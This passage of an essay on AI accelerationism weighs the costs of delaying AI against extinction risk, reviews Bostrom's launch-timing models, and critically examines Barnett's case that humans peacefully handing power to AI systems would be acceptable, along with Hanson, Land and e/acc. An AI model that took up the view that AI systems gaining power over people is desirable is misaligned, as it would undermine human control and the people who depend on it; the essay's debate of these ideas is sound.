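Chrysippus's reply also answers Drago. Calvin believed that God used preaching to bring the chosen to faith. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society cannot skip stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Someone can consistently believe an outcome is certain and still care when it comes. But Marx wanted to lessen the pain as well as shorten it, and the argument for haste is only about shortening it.

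Drago makes a better objection, that the doctrine makes people feel blameless for what they build. They are still responsible for it even if others would have built it anyway, just as a man who robs a house is a thief even if other burglars would have robbed it the next day.

### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone instead, then delaying it by a year would lead to about 60 million deaths. But each percentage point by which the delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone would save 80 million lives on average, so a reduction of 0.75 percentage points would offset those deaths.

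To justify a year's delay, the safety work done in that year would have to remove about a thirteenth of the risk if the risk is 10%, or three quarters of it if the risk is 1%. This is why Barnett accepts that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

The blog post *Guys I might be an e acc* starts from broad agreement with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument against building superintelligence, then checks whether a pause would be worthwhile. In its example, a ten-year pause lowers the risk from 10% to 5%. On those figures, the pause would lead to 600 million deaths and save 400 million lives. It would have to lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points to break even.

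The result changes little if cures arrive slowly. Suppose AI prevented 10 million deaths in its first year, 20 million in its second, and so on until it prevented all 60 million in its sixth. A year's delay would postpone each step by a year, so 10 million more people would die in each of six years, which is still 60 million in total.

How much life AI would add matters more. Suppose the average person has 40 years left and AI would add only 20. The 60 million people who died during a one-year delay would each lose those 20 years, or 1.2 billion years in total. If AI killed everyone, 8 billion people would lose 60 years each, or 480 billion years. The delay would then break even if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. It would also give everyone another year of life if AI was going to kill them anyway. At a risk of 10%, that is worth 800 million years on average, which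 makes up for most of the 1.2 billion lost.

The case for delay is much stronger if we count future generations. About 130 million babies are born each year. If we count everyone born in the next century as well as everyone alive now, extinction would end or prevent about 20 billion lives, and the break-even point would fall to 0.3 points. Some philosophers count everyone who might live over billions of years. Barnett cites a figure of more than 10²³ potential people. With that many, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by less than one part in a quadrillion.

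Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, observes that people almost never reason this way about anything else. He objects that such numbers make everyone now alive count for almost nothing. He also argues that most people do not share these priorities, since they have fewer children than earlier generations and worry mainly about people they know. This is a reasonable objection to letting the interests of 10²³ possible people decide every question, but a much weaker reason to ignore children who will be born in the next few decades, whom many people care about.

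Delay can also endanger future generations. If nuclear war and engineered diseases had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and AI would remove that danger, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to make up for it. Binder (2021) made this kind of calculation in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

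Spending on safety research, like delay, can reduce the danger from AI. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. On that basis, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Even someone who wants cures quickly should therefore want far more safety research.

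### A risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeded, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would therefore increase their life expectancy if the probability x of it killing everyone were below about 97%, the point at which (1 − x) × 1,400 equals 40.

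That calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk over time, so people can wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which the risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. Reaching that level would take about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, or eight months if it starts at 20%.

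Very slow progress on safety favours launching early, because waiting reduces the risk very little. If safety work removed only 2% of the risk each year, people in the model would do best to launch immediately at a risk of 50%. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because the work is soon done.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because a constant death rate has to be that high for them to have an average of 40 years left to live. The actual figure is about 0.75%, because most people are far from old age. At that rate, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

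Bostrom's later models add considerations such as a better quality of life and people's reluctance to risk the years of life they already expect. He also separates the time needed to develop the technology from any pause before its full use. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the technology becomes available, because researchers could then study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for months or a few years, and in some it is also worth speeding up development beforehand.

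This plan to hurry now and pause later does not suit a determinist well. Determinists argue that competition will make pausing very difficult, and hurrying now is much less attractive if nobody can pause later. Bostrom thinks that a leading company could safely use its lead to take precautions, but that any lead today is only a few months. He also warns that a government ban might move the work to the military or become permanent.

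People's interests in the timing also differ. An 80-year-old American has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, while a 10-year-old has about a 0.01% chance. If each cared only about surviving until AI could end ageing, the older person would accept a year's delay only if it lowered the risk by about 5 percentage points, while the child would accept it for a reduction of about 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

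Barnett says that a government harms patients if it stops AI companies from finding a cure, as someone would by holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Both surgical comparisons leave out that an operation endangers only the patient, who can refuse it, whereas launching a dangerous AI would also endanger everyone who would rather wait. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

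### Losing power peacefully

Even if AI killed nobody, people might lose control of society. Barnett distinguishes two ways this could happen. In violent disempowerment, AI systems take power by force, which he considers wrong and unlikely. In peaceful disempowerment, AI systems gain legal rights and people hand them power through law and trade. He thinks this would probably be good, or at least neutral, and hopes his work will help bring it about.

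In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett said it would be "OK" if people received less than 1% of the world's income but lived well and were generally treated well. He expected roughly that outcome, and thought perpetual poverty and oppression would be much worse but less likely.

This view has some merit. People already give up power voluntarily when they retire or sell a business, and a comfortable family is not usually wronged when someone else becomes richer. If AI systems had interests of their own, it might also be wrong to keep them all as property.

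But people can consent to each step without consenting to the result. The fish farmers on the polluted lake each choose to switch off their filters, though none of them wants the pollution. A board that gives control to AI because its rivals have done so consents only in this limited sense, and the employees it dismisses may not consent at all. Voters could approve a transfer of power more explicitly, but their children might want to reverse it. Britain joined the European Communities in 1973 and left the European Union in 2020, but voters would find it much harder to take power back from AI systems that ran the police and the courts.

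One critic asked Barnett what would happen if AI systems legally bought up farmland until many people could not support themselves. Barnett replied that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, whether people or AI caused it. He thinks this is unlikely because full automation would create so much wealth, and he counts on investments, welfare, charity and relatives to support people.

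Drago doubts that charity would be enough, and quotes an earlier essay in which Barnett argued that people are selfish, giving the example that owners of second homes could give them to the homeless but do not. Drago also quotes Barnett's warning that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and that AI might then be bad for human welfare. Barnett can answer that even selfish people might support others if doing so became cheap enough. But his hope for a peaceful transfer depends on property rights and welfare surviving after people have lost the power to defend them.

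Barnett also rejects the idea that a much stronger party will destroy a weaker one. He argues that people would gladly give mosquitoes stored animal blood if the mosquitoes could agree to stop biting, because this would be cheaper than wiping them out. The trade is impossible because mosquitoes cannot make agreements, but AI systems and people could. In his example, however, the mosquitoes receive blood in exchange for no longer doing harm. People whose work had no value could make a similar bargain only while they were able to cause trouble.

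### Welcoming what comes after people

The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to replace humanity and thinks of it as our descendants. In Info-Tech's interview *Robin Hanson*, he points out that farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers. He expects the new form to dominate again, and advises people to join it as best they can. He does not much mind whether the future shares his values, because human values have already changed so much. He wants a larger and more capable civilisation whose members find their lives about as worthwhile as most people have found theirs.

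Hanson's view is easier to accept if AI systems can find their lives worthwhile, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether they can. If they feel nothing, a vast civilisation of them would not meet his own standard. His historical comparison also leaves out how people fared during past transitions. Settlers killed many foragers or drove them off their land, while many farmers' children found industrial jobs in the cities. Under full automation, people would have no new jobs to move into.

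In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism and machine intelligence as a single process that strengthens itself and uses people as its materials. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in his 1994 essay "Meltdown". He welcomed the process without promising that people would benefit, so he did not need to show that automation would make anyone richer or healthier.

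Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour forms of life that capture and use more energy. The movement's early texts told readers that they could not stop the acceleration and might as well embrace it, and expressed no special loyalty to biological life. Many supporters are less radical and expect technology to help people. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, claimed in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths.

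Even if physics did favour such a process, that would not make it good. A forest fire releases energy much faster than a living forest does, but that is no reason to start one. Land's position is more consistent than Verdon's because it does not depend on people benefiting, but that also means it gives people who value their own lives no reason to help.

### Can a prediction make itself true?

Drago calls the claim that full automation is inevitable the most effective recruiting tactic of those who make it. The claim could also discourage officials from regulating AI and persuade competitors that nobody else will hold back. Whether these beliefs change the outcome depends partly on what each competitor would do if it trusted the others to hold back.

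Suppose two countries are deciding whether to build a dangerous AI. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both build, each gets 2. If only one builds, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 4q from holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q) from building. It should therefore hold back if q is more than two thirds. A warning that AI is inevitable could make both countries build if it lowered q from 80% to 50% for each, although both would have been better off holding back.

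If a country that builds alone gets 5 instead of 3, building is better whatever its rival does. The situation is then a true multipolar trap. Predictions don't affect the choice to build in such a trap unless they change the rewards, so the belief that full automation is inevitable is most dangerous when it can still be avoided.

In the computer chip industry, a prediction helped make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers and their suppliers later used the trend as a timetable, so each company invested expecting the others to be ready. But confidence in a prediction is not always enough to make it true. In the 1960s American officials expected airlines to buy hundreds of supersonic airliners. Congress stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971, and only 14 Concordes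 entered airline service.

An experiment could test whether believing that full automation is inevitable changes how people act. Researchers could give randomly chosen engineers or officials an essay arguing that it is inevitable, give others an essay arguing that people can still choose, and compare their later job applications or support for regulation. Showing that belief in inevitability and investment in AI have risen together would not be enough, since better AI could cause both. Research on election forecasts provides a partial precedent. In a 2020 paper, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported that people were less willing to pay to vote in an experimental game when a forecast gave one side a very high chance of winning.

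Even a large effect on individuals might not change the course of AI. If engineers who refused to work for Mechanize were easy to replace, their beliefs would affect who built the technology but hardly affect when it arrived. To detect a wider effect, researchers would need to find cases where expectations changed without any technical news and check whether investment, hiring or legislation changed too.
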